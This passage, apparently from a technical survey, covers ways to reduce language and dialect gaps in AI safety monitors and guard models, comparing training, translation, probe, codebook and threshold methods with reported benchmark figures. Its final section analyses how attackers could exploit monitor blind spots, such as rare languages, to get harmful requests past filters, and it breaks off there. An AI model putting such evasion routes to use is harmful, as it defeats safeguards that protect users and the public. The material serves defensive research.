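For example, suppose two groups start with weights of 0.5 each and have losses of 0.2 and 1.0, and the step size is 1. Step 2 gives 0.5 × e^0.2 ≈ 0.61 and 0.5 × e^1.0 ≈ 1.36. Dividing both by their total of 1.97 gives weights of 0.31 and 0.69. If the losses stay the same, the next round changes the weights to 0.17 and 0.83, and after ten rounds the second group has more than 99.9% of the weight.

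Normally the losses change during training. The extra weight lowers the second group's loss and may raise the first group's, and the weights stop changing once the two losses are equal. Developers also use much smaller steps. With η = 0.01, the second group's weight takes 100 rounds to rise from 0.50 to 0.69.

The algorithm adds less than 5% to the running time. Sagawa and colleagues proved that it approaches the best possible worst-group loss when the loss is a convex function of the parameters, meaning that any local minimum is also a global minimum. The remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T steps, so halving it takes about four times as many steps. The proof covers linear probes but not guard models, whose loss isn't convex, although the algorithm behaved well on the neural networks they trained.

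### Large models that fit every training group

Group DRO controls the loss on training examples, but a large model can fit those perfectly and still fail on new ones. Once every training loss is near zero, so are the average and the maximum, leaving group DRO nothing to improve. The group weights also stop changing, because each update multiplies them by exp(η × 0), which is 1.

Sagawa and colleagues demonstrated this on three datasets in which a misleading feature usually appears with one label. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show one on land. In CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair, blond men are rare. In MultiNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction. The table compares worst-group accuracy on new examples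 under average-loss training and group DRO.

| Training settings | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, trained until it fits the data | 60.0% / 76.9% | 41.1% / 41.1% | 65.7% / 66.4% |
| Strong penalty on large parameters | 21.3% / 84.6% | 37.8% / 86.7% | not reported |
| Stopped early | 6.7% / 86.0% | 25.0% / 88.3% | 66.0% / 77.7% |

With standard settings, models reached at least 99% training accuracy in every group, and group DRO helped only on Waterbirds. The other two rows use regularization, which stops a model from fitting its training data perfectly. One form adds λ times the sum of the squared parameters to the loss. Sagawa and colleagues raised λ from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. On MultiNLI, results with this penalty were similar to or worse than those without it, but stopping training early worked.

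Regularization leaves a model with some training errors, and the training objective determines which groups they fall in. Average-loss training leaves them in the rare group, so regularization lowered its worst-group accuracy even further on Waterbirds and CelebA. Group DRO spreads the errors more evenly, which lowered average accuracy by one to three points when training stopped early.

Models still tend to do worse on new examples from small groups than on the training examples. Sagawa and colleagues compensated by adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of examples in the group and C is a constant the developer chooses. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss of the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 to that of the largest group, with about 3,500 images. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to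 93.7%. Doubling C favoured the small groups too much and made the model worse on the large ones.

A guard model with billions of parameters could easily memorise a few dozen Yoruba examples. Its developers would therefore need to choose the amount of regularization by measuring worst-group accuracy on examples kept out of training, with enough labelled Yoruba examples among them to make the measurement reliable.

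### Groups whose loss can't fall

The algorithm gives more weight to groups with high loss, even when the loss is high because the labels are wrong. Suppose annotators mislabelled a random 20% of the examples in one dialect. Unless the monitor memorises the mistakes, the lowest average loss it can reach there is about 0.50. If the loss in another group is 0.30, the mislabelled dialect gains weight at every step, and with η = 0.01 it would have 98% of the weight after 2,000 steps. Lowering the other group's loss from 0.30 to 0.05 would not improve the objective, because the maximum loss would stay at 0.50.

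With dialects, group DRO could realistically give the most weight to fitting annotators' mistakes. Sap and colleagues showed that annotators' judgements of tweets in African American English change when they learn about the dialect, so labels for such tweets are probably less reliable.

The weight problem is clearest in speech recognition. In *CTC-DRO*, Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025) trained models to transcribe several languages, treating each language as a group. They used the connectionist temporal classification (CTC) loss, which adds up the probabilities of all the ways to line up a transcript with the audio and is usually higher for longer recordings. Spanish had many long recordings, so group DRO gave it a large weight, even though it was among the languages the models transcribed best. If one language has the highest loss throughout training, group DRO eventually gives it all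 the weight, and the models get worse at the others.

Bartelds and colleagues made two changes. To make the losses comparable, they filled each batch with about 50 seconds of audio from a single language and used the batch's total loss. They also slowed the growth of weights that are already large. Step 2 of the algorithm becomes

new weight ∝ q_g × exp(η × L_g / (q_g + α)),

where α is a constant. The weights now settle where q_g + α is proportional to L_g, instead of moving entirely to one group. With α = 0.1 and losses that stay at 0.50 and 0.30, they settle at 0.65 and 0.35, whereas under ordinary group DRO they would approach 1 and 0. As α grows, the rule turns back into ordinary group DRO.

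This method lowered the error rate of the worst-performing language in all five sets of languages tested, by up to 47.1%. The average error across languages fell by up to 32.9%. A guard model that returns a one-word verdict doesn't have the length problem, because the loss covers only that word. The smoother weights could still limit the damage from noisy labels, but the noisy group would keep more weight than it should.

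Group DRO can also lower the accuracy of language models. In *STaR-DRO*, Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four Llama models with 1 to 70 billion parameters to label messages between patients and clinicians, using nine types of communication as groups. On the three smaller models, standard group DRO lowered F1 by an average of 1.9 points for the main labels and 1.6 for the detailed ones. The training set had only 448 messages, and the rarest types appeared in few batches, so chance variation in the losses shifted the group weights.

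Fodeh and colleagues' method averages each group's loss over time, raises the weight only of groups that stay hard, and never lowers the weight of the others. The gains were modest for a fairly complicated method. Average F1 across both kinds of label was 1.1 points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning and 2.2 points higher than with standard group DRO.

### Labelled groups that don't overlap

Each training example needs a group label because the algorithm applies a separate weight to each group. The algorithm also assumes that each example belongs to exactly one group. CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, breaks this assumption because a comment can mention several identities. Liu and colleagues therefore trained with four groups, based on whether a comment was toxic and whether it mentioned any identity, and then measured accuracy on the usual sixteen groups.

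The examples must also represent the group well. Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, point out that group DRO usually assumes they do. If a monitor's Hausa training data consists of machine translations from English, group DRO minimizes the loss on translated Hausa, but the loss on messages that Hausa speakers write could still be high. Their method alters each training example in the direction that raises the loss most, with a penalty for large changes, and calculates the group losses from the altered examples. This prepares a model for small differences within a group, but small changes to a formal translation are unlikely to produce slang or a mixture of two languages.

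### Methods that need fewer group labels

*Just Train Twice*, by Liu and colleagues, uses a model's mistakes in place of group labels. A developer trains a first model to minimise average loss, collects the training examples it gets wrong, and trains a second model on data that repeats those examples many times. The developer stops training the first model early because a model that had memorised the training data would make no mistakes to collect.

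On CivilComments, the worst group made up 0.9% of the training data but 7.8% of the first model's errors, and the errors included 97% of that group's examples. The results were as follows:

| Method | Group labels in training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | No | 92.6% | 57.4% |
| Training on the highest-loss examples | No | 92.5% | 60.5% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 91.1% | 69.3% |
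| Group DRO | Yes | 88.9% | 69.9% |

The second row is the training version of conditional value at risk. It reselects the highest-loss examples throughout training, while Just Train Twice fixes its list of errors once. The difference seems to matter, since worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 88.6% when Liu and colleagues updated the list every 50 passes through the data and 77.1% when they updated it every 10.

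Just Train Twice still needs some group labels, because the developer needs worst-group accuracy to choose how long to train the first model and how many times to repeat the examples it got wrong. When Liu and colleagues made those choices by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 86.7% to 62.5%. A validation set of 119 labelled images was enough to avoid this, but a set half that size gave only 76.0%. The method also can't distinguish a rare example from a mislabelled one, so noisy labels are likely to be a problem here too.

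Another method is to train a model by average loss, freeze everything except its last layer, and retrain that layer on a small held-out set with equal numbers of examples from each group. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) describe it in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. It works if the model has learned the right features but gives too much weight to a misleading one. They trained one model on images with no waterbirds on land and no landbirds on water. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary images but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with grey, so the model had learned to recognise the birds.

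In one test, Kirichenko and colleagues stacked an image of a handwritten digit, which is easy to classify, on top of a harder image of a car or truck. When the digit predicted the label perfectly in training, retraining the last layer couldn't fully recover the information about the vehicle.

Retraining only the last layer takes minutes, and a linear activation probe is much like a last layer on the protected model. Aziz and colleagues found that activations usually separate harmful from harmless prompts even in languages where models often fail to refuse, which suggests that a few balanced examples per language could help considerably. Retraining would help less with softly worded requests if the protected model barely represents them as harmful.

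Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2021), in *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, replace the fixed groups with a second model, the adversary. It is a small language model that assigns a probability to each text and its label. During training, the adversary learns to give more probability to the kinds of example that the classifier gets wrong, and

weight of an example = adversary's current probability / its original probability.

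All weights start at 1, so training begins by minimizing the ordinary average loss. Because a language model gives similar texts similar probabilities, it can raise the weight of a whole dialect without any dialect labels. A penalty keeps the model's distribution close to the real data, so that it can't put most of the weight on a few impossible examples.

Michel and colleagues tested this on the two collections of labelled tweets that Sap and colleagues had studied. They used software to sort the tweets into four varieties of English, and each combination of variety and label formed a group. The table shows worst-group accuracy, averaged over five runs.

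| Method | Group labels | Smaller collection | Larger collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | None | 53.2% | 19.6% |
| Learned adversary | None | 69.1% | 30.3% |
| Average-loss training | Validation only | 53.2% | 34.1% |
| Learned adversary | Validation only | 63.1% | 47.6% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 74.5% | 55.2% |

The adversary helped in both collections, but group DRO with known groups did better. On the larger collection, using group labels only to choose which version of an ordinary classifier to keep raised worst-group accuracy from 19.6% to 34.1%, more than the adversary achieved without labels. Group DRO also lowered average accuracy on that collection from 81.6% to 72.4%.

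The figures for the smaller collection are harder to trust. Group DRO's published average accuracy there is 65.8%, lower than its worst-group accuracy, which is impossible if both cover the same groups. Michel and colleagues merged groups with fewer than 100 test examples when calculating worst-group accuracy, so the two figures may use different groupings. In both collections, a classifier could also score better by copying any dialect bias in the annotators' labels.

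These toxicity results are from 2021 and come from small classifiers, so they are better evidence about how the methods compare than about what a current guard model could achieve.

### A direct test on a safety filter

Kim and colleagues audited image-generator filters and found that they treat English dialects differently. They also trained new filters to see what closes the gap, using DistilBERT, the small language model behind the NSFW-T filter. They divided their prompts into twelve groups, one for each combination of six varieties of English and two labels, then kept the amount of training data fixed and varied the share in standard English. All versions of a prompt went into either the training set or the test set, so the filter couldn't succeed by recognising a prompt it had seen in another dialect.

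Like many others, Kim and colleagues combined the group DRO loss with batches containing equal numbers of examples from each group. To separate the effects of these two changes, they added a version with balanced batches but the ordinary average loss. The table gives worst-group accuracy and its standard deviation over ten random seeds.

| Standard English in training | Average-loss training | Balanced batches | Group DRO |
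|---|---|---|---|
| 99.0% | 99.5% ± 1.0 | 99.7% ± 0.4 | 99.9% ± 0.2 |
| 99.5% | 84.6% ± 19.7 | 90.8% ± 16.6 | 91.5% ± 17.2 |
| 100% | 68.2% ± 17.3 | not possible | not possible |

The errors were almost entirely false alarms. When 99.5% of the data was standard English, the false positive rate in a dialect differed from the standard English rate by an average of 5.2 percentage points after average-loss training, 3.0 with balanced batches and 2.9 with group DRO. Recall hardly differed. Kim and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from balanced exposure to the dialects rather than from the worst-group objective.

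The averages fit that conclusion, but the results vary too much between runs to establish it. If the runs are independent, the 6.2-point gain from balanced batches has a standard error of about 8 points, as does the further 0.7-point gain from group DRO. Reliably detecting a true difference of 6.2 points would take roughly 130 runs per method, and detecting 0.7 points would take about 9,000. Kim and colleagues note that the failures are intermittent. The average is above 90% and the standard deviation is 17 points, so most runs were probably close to perfect while a few failed badly.

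The small amount of dialect data explains the instability. The training set had about 4,150 prompts, so at 99.5% standard English only about 21 were in dialect, or about two for each combination of dialect and label. With balanced batches, each of those prompts would appear about 500 times over three passes through the data. Adding about 21 more dialect prompts, which lowered the share of standard English to 99.0%, raised worst-group accuracy to at least 99.5% with every method and helped this filter far more than changing the algorithm did.

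The task was also unusually easy. The harmful prompts came from a collection of risky image requests. The harmless ones started as captions of everyday photographs, which GPT-5.4 had expanded with terms such as "35mm lens" and "8k". A filter could therefore learn to tell the two sources apart by style, without learning much about harm. With equal amounts of all six varieties, worst-group accuracy was 99.95%, far better than any real monitor achieves on difficult requests. Kim and colleagues checked that no test prompts duplicated training prompts and attribute the high accuracy to a real difference between harmful and harmless content. Their check rules out memorised prompts, but the filter could still have relied on differences in style between the sources.

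Group DRO also has little effect on training when the task is easy. Kim and colleagues trained for about 780 steps with a step size of 0.01. If one group's loss had stayed 0.1 above another's throughout, its weight would have ended up only about twice as large. On a task where the losses soon approach zero, the weights probably stayed close to equal, which would make group DRO almost the same as training with balanced batches. Kim and colleagues also made no adjustment for group size and kept the final version of each model instead of choosing one by worst-group accuracy. The test is therefore weak evidence about how well-tuned group DRO would perform on harder requests.

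### Balanced data or a worst-group objective

Evidence from other datasets also suggests that much of group DRO's benefit comes from balancing. Kirichenko and colleagues cite a study by Idrissi and colleagues, who found that simple methods, such as discarding examples from large groups or giving small groups more weight, can compete with more complicated ones when carefully tuned. Liu and colleagues report that balancing toxic and non-toxic comments on CivilComments achieves about the same worst-group accuracy as group DRO, without using identity labels.

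Sagawa and colleagues made the most direct comparison that favours the worst-group objective. They compared group DRO with training on examples drawn from each group with equal probability, and tuned both methods by worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset | Average-loss training | Balanced sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

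On the two image datasets, balanced sampling alone provided nearly nine-tenths of the total gain. The remaining three to six points could partly reflect tuning, since group DRO had an extra setting to tune, the size adjustment. On MultiNLI, however, balanced sampling did slightly worse than average-loss training, while group DRO gained 11 points.

The likely reason is that a group's size is a poor guide to its difficulty. Balanced sampling gives a rare group more weight even if the model already handles it well, which can leave less weight for a common group that is harder. Suppose a monitor has few Danish examples but does well in Danish because it resembles other languages in the training data, while indirect English requests are common and often get past it. Balanced sampling would give Danish more weight, whereas group DRO would shift weight to the indirect requests.

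There is also a theoretical argument for the worst-group objective. Suppose training can produce one of three models, with these losses on two groups:

| Model | Loss, group 1 | Loss, group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Model C has the lowest worst-group loss, but no fixed weights would select it. With equal weights, models A and B both have an average loss of 0.55, lower than C's 0.6, and any other weights lower the average for one of them further. Sagawa and colleagues give a similar counterexample for non-convex losses, but prove that when the loss is convex, some fixed weights lead to the group DRO solution. For a linear probe, then, the right fixed weights can achieve the same result as the worst-group objective. Equal weights aren't necessarily the right ones, though, and finding the right ones is as hard as solving the original problem.

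Recent work on data allocation also weakens the case for exact balance. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, trained models on 343 mixtures of four groups for each of several image and text datasets. Many unequal mixtures did about as well as the balanced one, and some did better. They also derived a formula for which group to add data to first, based on the current mixture and an estimate of how easily a model can recognise the label and the misleading feature. For simplicity, the formula assumes that the features follow normal distributions.

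In one example based on Waterbirds, repeating examples until the groups were balanced left worst-group accuracy almost unchanged (37.6% before and 36.6% after). Repeating them to match the formula's recommended mixture raised it to 54.1%. Discarding examples worked much better than repeating them, with or without the formula. But the published figures for discarding down to exact balance can't be right, because the average across groups (77.7%) is lower than the worst group's accuracy (83.7%). The formula is hard to extend beyond a few two-way attributes, so it isn't yet practical for a monitor that covers dozens of languages.

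Pan and colleagues report that their allocation can improve group DRO further, so the two approaches can be combined. None of these comparisons involves a current guard model or an activation probe tested across languages, where groups differ in both size and difficulty. A developer can easily make that comparison, because group DRO with balanced batches, equal starting weights and a step size of zero is the same as balanced training. Raising the step size then shows whether the worst-group objective helps. Each setting needs several runs, because differences between random seeds can be larger than the effect.

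## Closing gaps with data, translation and separate thresholds

Group DRO and balanced sampling only reweight a monitor's existing training examples. A developer with no usable examples from a group has to add some, rely on what the monitor learned from other languages, or translate the group's messages into a language the monitor handles well. If the monitor already separates harmful from harmless messages in that group, a separate threshold for the group may be enough.

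### Training data in many languages

When HaloGuard's developers translated harmful English prompts to teach the guard a new language, it learned to treat non-Latin script itself as a sign of harm. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that the guard flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as harmful with near-total confidence.

The developers then translated prompts in pairs, matching each harmful prompt with a harmless one on the same topic that uses much of the same vocabulary. For example, one pair might combine a request for help choosing an accelerant for arson with a question about how fire investigators detect accelerants. Both prompts in each pair appear in 46 languages besides English, so a monitor can't tell whether a prompt is harmful from its script or topic alone.

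Language models tend to turn slang into formal prose when they translate, so the developers had the translating model name each prompt's register and tone before translating it. Software then removed refusals and repetitive text, and a second model checked that each harmful prompt still contained the same request. In Amharic, this last check rejected 29 of 30 translations that a manual review found accurate. The developers switched it off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba, which were among the languages that most needed checking.

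Adding languages can also make a guard worse in English. Recall on harmful English prompts fell when the developers added translations without limits, so they capped each language's contribution, which left English at 37% of the 1.2 million training examples.

The table gives the false positive rate, then the share of harmful prompts missed, on PolyGuardPrompts, a test in 17 languages. The group averages are consistent with the overall average only if "Indic" means Hindi alone and "Southeast Asian" means Thai alone.

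| Language group | Smaller model (0.8B) | Larger model (4B) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% / 0.3% | 16.1% / 0.3% |
| European and Semitic | 16.2% / 1.0% | 12.7% / 1.3% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 22.5% / 1.4% | 17.6% / 1.9% |
| Arabic-script | 22.9% / 2.0% | 17.8% / 2.6% |
| Indic | 68.5% / 5.8% | 60.7% / 9.3% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% / 8.7% | 52.6% / 12.0% |

The developers compare their results for each language group with English error rates from other benchmarks (4.3% false positives and 9.5% missed harm). They conclude that the smaller model's lagging groups over-flag rather than miss harm, and that every group over-flags far more than English. Compared with English on the same test, however, most groups have similar false positive rates, and the European and Semitic group does better. Hindi and Thai have about three times as many false positives as English and 20 to 30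 times as many misses.

The low miss rate in Hindi also depends on flagging most prompts. If scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, the smaller model's mean scores for harmful and harmless prompts are about 3.5 standard deviations apart in English but only 1.1 in Hindi. Raising the Hindi threshold to match the English false positive rate of 22.1% would cut Hindi recall from 94% to about 63%.

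*HaloGuard 1.0* attributes the lag in Indic and Southeast Asian languages to thin coverage, stating that these two groups have the smallest share of harmful examples. Its figures contradict this. Harmful prompts make up 28.7% of the Indic data and 30.1% of the Southeast Asian data, compared with 25.4% for Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Indic languages also average about 16,000 examples each, the same as European languages. Poor translations or weaknesses in the underlying model are more likely causes than a shortage of examples.

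The test includes none of the seven African languages in the training data, so it doesn't show whether the translations helped in those languages. Mixed-language messages also remain a weakness. The instructions for Hindi required its native script, so the translated data probably contains little romanised Hindi, which is a blind spot for Qwen3Guard.

PolyGuard's developers used more data in fewer languages. Bansal and Mishra put its training set at 1.9 million examples in 17 languages, drawn from human-checked machine translations and real conversations. The 7-billion-parameter version has an F1 of 87.1% on PolyGuardPrompts, between HaloGuard's 86.1% and 88.0%. PolyGuard's developers also built this test, and PolyGuard had an advantage on it because its training data and the test share an English source. It does less well outside its 17 languages, as its lower recall in Burmese on SEA-SafeguardBench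 showed.

Azime and colleagues trained a 270-million-parameter guard for African languages. They started from a model already adapted to these languages and used an enlarged version of AfriGuard, with machine-generated scenarios from 40 countries. The guard is competitive with the 9-billion-parameter version of ShieldGemma, but ShieldGemma was hardly better than guessing on this test. The new guard still does better in English than in the African languages.

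Another of their experiments shows the effect of the data more clearly. They fine-tuned Tiny Aya Earth, a small general model, on AfriGuard prompts paired with suitable answers or refusals. Its F1 at telling safe from unsafe African-language prompts rose from 75.5% to 86.8%, although the training examples had no explicit safety labels. The test scenarios were new, but Grok 3 and Google Translate produced both the training and test prompts, so the gain could be smaller on messages that people write themselves.

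### Transfer from 13 languages to 100

Collecting data in every language is expensive, and related languages may not all need their own. Bansal and Mishra chose CREST's training languages with XLM-R, a language model pretrained on text in 100 languages:

1. They translated a set of harmful prompts into all 100 languages.
2. They ran the translations through XLM-R and averaged its activations for each language.
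3. A clustering algorithm sorted the averages into eight groups of similar languages.
4. They picked one or two languages with plenty of data from each group, 13 in total, and fine-tuned XLM-R on about 30,000 labelled examples translated into each.

They then tested CREST on 11 low-resource languages that it hadn't seen in safety training. These are F1 scores for the larger version:

| Language | Average of six tests | Aegis 2.0 | JBB-Behaviors |
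|---|---|---|---|
| English | 86.3% | 85.2% | 78.1% |
| Average of the 11 | 84.8% | 81.3% | 73.7% |
| Icelandic | 82.6% | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| Hausa | 83.9% | 78.3% | 71.5% |
| Thai | 84.7% | 79.8% | 68.6% |

The average gap of 1.6 points is misleadingly small because four of the six tests contain only harmful prompts, so a guard that flagged everything would score 100% on them. The other two tests, shown separately, also include harmless prompts, and the gap on them is about four points. Half of the JBB-Behaviors prompts are harmless, so a guard that flagged everything would score 67% on that test, only slightly below CREST's score in Thai.

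This is still good transfer for such a small model, but the evidence covers just 11 of the 87 languages without safety training data, and all of it comes from machine-translated tests. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, a set of harmful questions about local cultures, the larger version's F1 was 56.8%, so it caught about 40% of them. The smaller version caught about 53%.

The choice of language within a cluster seems to matter. A version trained only on Hindi averaged 85.6% across 15 Indic languages, while one trained only on Sindhi averaged 78.0%. The Hindi version scored slightly higher than the Sindhi version on Sindhi itself (86.1% against 85.6%), perhaps because the Sindhi translations were worse. But training on a language from the wrong cluster lowered scores by only one to four points, and Bansal and Mishra don't compare their 13 languages with 13 chosen some other way. The clustering may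 therefore contribute less than XLM-R's pretraining.

That pretraining also limits CREST's coverage. The published clusters include Amharic, Hausa, Oromo and Swahili, but not the other six African languages in AfriGuard.

### Layers that agree across languages

A probe can avoid the need for a separate multilingual guard if the protected model represents a sentence and its translation in similar ways. Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, look for the layer where this is most true. For each layer, they calculate

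U-Score = average similarity of translated pairs − average similarity of unrelated pairs,

where similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists of activations. The subtraction matters because some layers make all sentences look alike. Suppose translated pairs have a similarity of 0.95 in one layer and unrelated pairs 0.90. The U-Score is only 0.05. A layer with similarities of 0.80 and 0.30 scores 0.50, so it is much better at representing meaning separately from language.

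In Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, layer 57 of 81 scored highest. Verma and colleagues averaged its activations over each prompt's tokens and trained a small neural network on the averages, using 2,800 prompts translated into 29 natural languages and eight ciphers, such as shifted alphabets. Average accuracy on four tests of toxic text was 73.4% with layer 57, 68.3% with layer 75 and 59.1% with the last layer.

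OmniGuard was 88.3% accurate in high-resource languages and 85.6% accurate in low-resource ones, while PolyGuard was 94.5% and 79.2% accurate. OmniGuard therefore has the smaller gap but is less accurate in high-resource languages. Like other probes, it is fast, taking 0.04 seconds on a speed test that took the fastest guard 4.85 seconds.

The accuracy figures are a poor measure of false alarms. Nine of the 13 multilingual test sets evidently contain almost nothing but harmful prompts, because a classifier that hardly flagged anything scored below 1% on each. PolyGuard was one to three points more accurate than OmniGuard on all four sets that mix harmful and harmless prompts. In languages absent from its training, OmniGuard beat a fine-tuned PolyGuard overall, by 81.9% to 75.1%, but was less accurate on both mixed sets in that comparison. OmniGuard may simply flag prompts more readily in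 low-resource languages.

The method also needs access to activations, so it is available to a company running its own model but not to a customer using a closed model through an API. And if the protected model understands little of a language, its activations give the probe little information about text in that language.

### Translating before classifying

An operator can translate non-English text into English and use an English guard instead of making the monitor multilingual. *X-Guard* (Upadhayay and Behzadan, 2025) does this with three components. Software detects the language and sends English text straight to the guard. A translation model, mBART-50, first translates other text into English. The guard, a 3-billion-parameter model, writes a short assessment and then a verdict.

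They extended mBART-50 from about 50 languages to 132 by fine-tuning it on translations of harmful and harmless chatbot answers, since ordinary translation models may have seen little harmful text. The guard's accuracy was 97.2% on 500 English texts and 70.4% on their translations into all 132 languages. If the guard were 97.2% accurate when a translation kept the relevant meaning and 50% accurate, by guessing, when it didn't, the meaning would have survived in only about 43% of cases.

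The losses also occur in languages with plenty of data. X-Guard scored 70.4% in French and 70.8% in Spanish, well below Llama Guard 3's 87.2% and 80.6%, but it scored higher in Hindi, 85.0% to 72.8%. Upadhayay and Behzadan traced low scores in several languages to specific translation failures. A single wrong verb can remove the harmful meaning before the text reaches the guard, as in the Bengali version of the hot-wiring question.

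X-Guard's poor average is weak evidence against translation in general, because a better translator might change the result considerably. *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (Alanova, Minko and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Bell and colleagues in which translating first beat multilingual classifiers at detecting toxic text, especially in low-resource languages.

Some problems would remain even with a good translator:

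- **Slang and local meanings.** X-Guard's translator learned from Google translations, and Upadhayay and Behzadan acknowledge that this limits its grasp of native slang and culturally specific harm.
- **Mixed languages.** On 100 prompts that each combined questions in several languages, X-Guard translated the questions one at a time and reached 83% accuracy, against Llama Guard 3's 62%. People who switch languages in the middle of a sentence leave no such neat boundaries.
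- **Delay.** The guard can't start until the translator has written out the English text token by token, so long messages take longer to check.

### Comparison with stored attacks

Alanova and colleagues compare each new prompt with a codebook, a stored list of known harmful prompts that contains 13,811 English attacks. They use a model that gives texts with similar meanings similar lists of numbers, whatever their language. The monitor flags a prompt if its similarity to any stored attack is above a threshold. This method needs no training, and the operator can add new attacks at any time.

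They tested English prompts and machine translations into Russian, Chinese and Arabic. The table shows recall at a false positive rate of about 1%.

| Test | English | Translations |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Attempts to override a model's instructions | 25.6% | 20.1–22.8% |
| 2. Similar attacks, mostly standard templates | 91.9% | 78.5–87.7% |
| 3. JailbreakBench, varied harmful requests | 23.0% | 14.0–21.0% |
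| 4. Aegis 2.0, the most varied | 3.3% | 4.5–6.4% |

The method transfers well between languages when attackers reuse familiar templates. It fails on Aegis 2.0 in every language, so the lack of a language gap there does not show that it works. Recall was low even on the first test, which comes from the same collection as the codebook.

Storing more attacks doesn't solve this, because each added attack is another one that a harmless prompt might resemble. At a much looser threshold on the first test, using the full codebook instead of a quarter of it raised English recall from 94.8% to 98.1%, but it also raised false positives from 63% to 80%.

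Alanova and colleagues also report that the filter reduced successful attacks on three protected models by an average of 96% on the first test and 19% on the fourth. The filter can't have achieved the 96% reduction at a false positive rate of 1%. The published figures imply that nearly four-fifths of the 500 harmful prompts would have got past it at that rate, but only between 4 and 14 did in most of the translated runs.

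### A threshold for each group

Separate thresholds take almost no extra computation to run. An operator can set each group's threshold with harmless text alone, by finding the score that 1% of the group's harmless messages exceed. Ordinary traffic is nearly all harmless, so this takes little labelling. With 10,000 messages, the resulting false positive rate will usually be within 0.2 percentage points of the 1% target, but with 100, the threshold depends on a single message's score.

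In the earlier example of groups A, B and C, this rule would correct the errors for group C, whose scores all run one point too high, but it would not help group B, whose harmful and harmless scores overlap too much.

Real monitors show both patterns. On the Burmese prompts in SEA-SafeguardBench, a lower threshold would help ShieldGemma but not OpenAI's service, whose scores were no better than guesses. HaloGuard has separate thresholds for types of harm but not for languages, and its Hindi results resemble group B's.

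The codebook study tested a separate threshold for each language. To keep false positives near 1% on the first set of attacks, Alanova and colleagues needed a threshold of 0.79 in English but only 0.73 to 0.75 in the translations. At those thresholds, recall was 27% in English and 23% to 25% in the translations. Using the English threshold for every language could only have lowered recall in the translations.

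On the second set, the order reversed, with a threshold of 0.60 in English and 0.70 in every translation. No single adjustment for a language therefore works for all kinds of traffic. An operator should set thresholds using text like the messages it receives and recheck them when the traffic changes.

Separate thresholds also require the operator to know each message's group. If software mistakes 10% of group A's messages for group C's and applies group C's higher threshold, recall on those messages falls from 75% to 37%, which lowers group A's overall recall to 71%. If it mistakes 10% of group C's messages for group A's, the false positive rate in group C rises from 1% to 1.8%. These averages assume random mistakes. In practice, the mistakes will probably fall mostly on short, romanised or mixed-language messages, whose senders would repeatedly get the wrong threshold.

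Group labels are even less reliable for dialects, and they may not exist for a new kind of agent failure or an indirectly worded request. Detecting unfamiliar input and retraining on varied wording are more useful in these cases, because neither requires the operator to identify the group when a message arrives.

### Which remedy suits which cause

These studies use different tests and often omit false positive rates by language, so we can't rank the remedies by comparing their scores. How each remedy works is a better guide to when it is worth trying.

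| Cause of the gap | Remedy to try | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Scores run too high or too low, but AUROC is good | Separate threshold | Messages whose group software can't identify |
| Few safety examples in a language the underlying model knows | Harmful and harmless examples in that language, or training in a related one | Slang and mixed languages, unless the examples include them |
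| The guard's underlying model barely knows the language | Translation into English, or a different underlying model | Meaning lost in translation |
| The protected model recognises the harm but the guard doesn't | Probe on a layer that agrees across languages | Languages the protected model doesn't understand |
| The guard relies on script, dialect or wording | Matched harmful and harmless examples that share the feature | Features nobody thought to vary |
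| Attackers reuse known prompts in translation | Codebook of stored attacks | New or varied requests |
| The harm depends on local norms | Examples and labels from local speakers | Cases on which local speakers disagree |

An operator can combine remedies, but running several monitors on every message accumulates false alarms from each of them. It makes more sense to translate only messages in languages where the main monitor has a low AUROC. Most messages then avoid the translation delay, and a multilingual guard can still handle languages such as French, where translation did more harm than good in X-Guard's test.

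## Whether attackers can exploit the gaps

Every remedy leaves some gaps open, and someone who wants harmful help from a model might try to use them. For a blind spot to help an attacker, four things have to be true:

1. The monitor misses more harmful requests in some subgroup, such as a rare language.
2. The attacker can cheaply move a request into that subgroup without losing its meaning.
3. The protected model still understands the request there and answers it.
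4. The answer is useful to the attacker.

Many monitors have such subgroups, for example Tamil for WildGuard. Sabadin and colleagues note that the reported coverage of guard models now reaches 119 languages, but that their multilingual training data relies heavily on machine translations from English. A guard model with wide coverage may therefore still be weak in some languages.

Tests of monitors alone can't show whether the other three conditions hold, because those depend on the attacker and the protected model. Most attack studies have the opposite limitation, because they test the protected model without a separate monitor.

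### Multiplying the probabilities

Suppose an attacker can send a request in English or in a rare language. These invented figures show how the chance of success might differ:

| Step | English | Rare language |
|---|---|---|
| The request keeps its meaning | 100% | 90% |
| The model answers it | 5% | 15% |
| The monitor misses it | 20% | 70% |
| The answer is useful | 90% | 40% |
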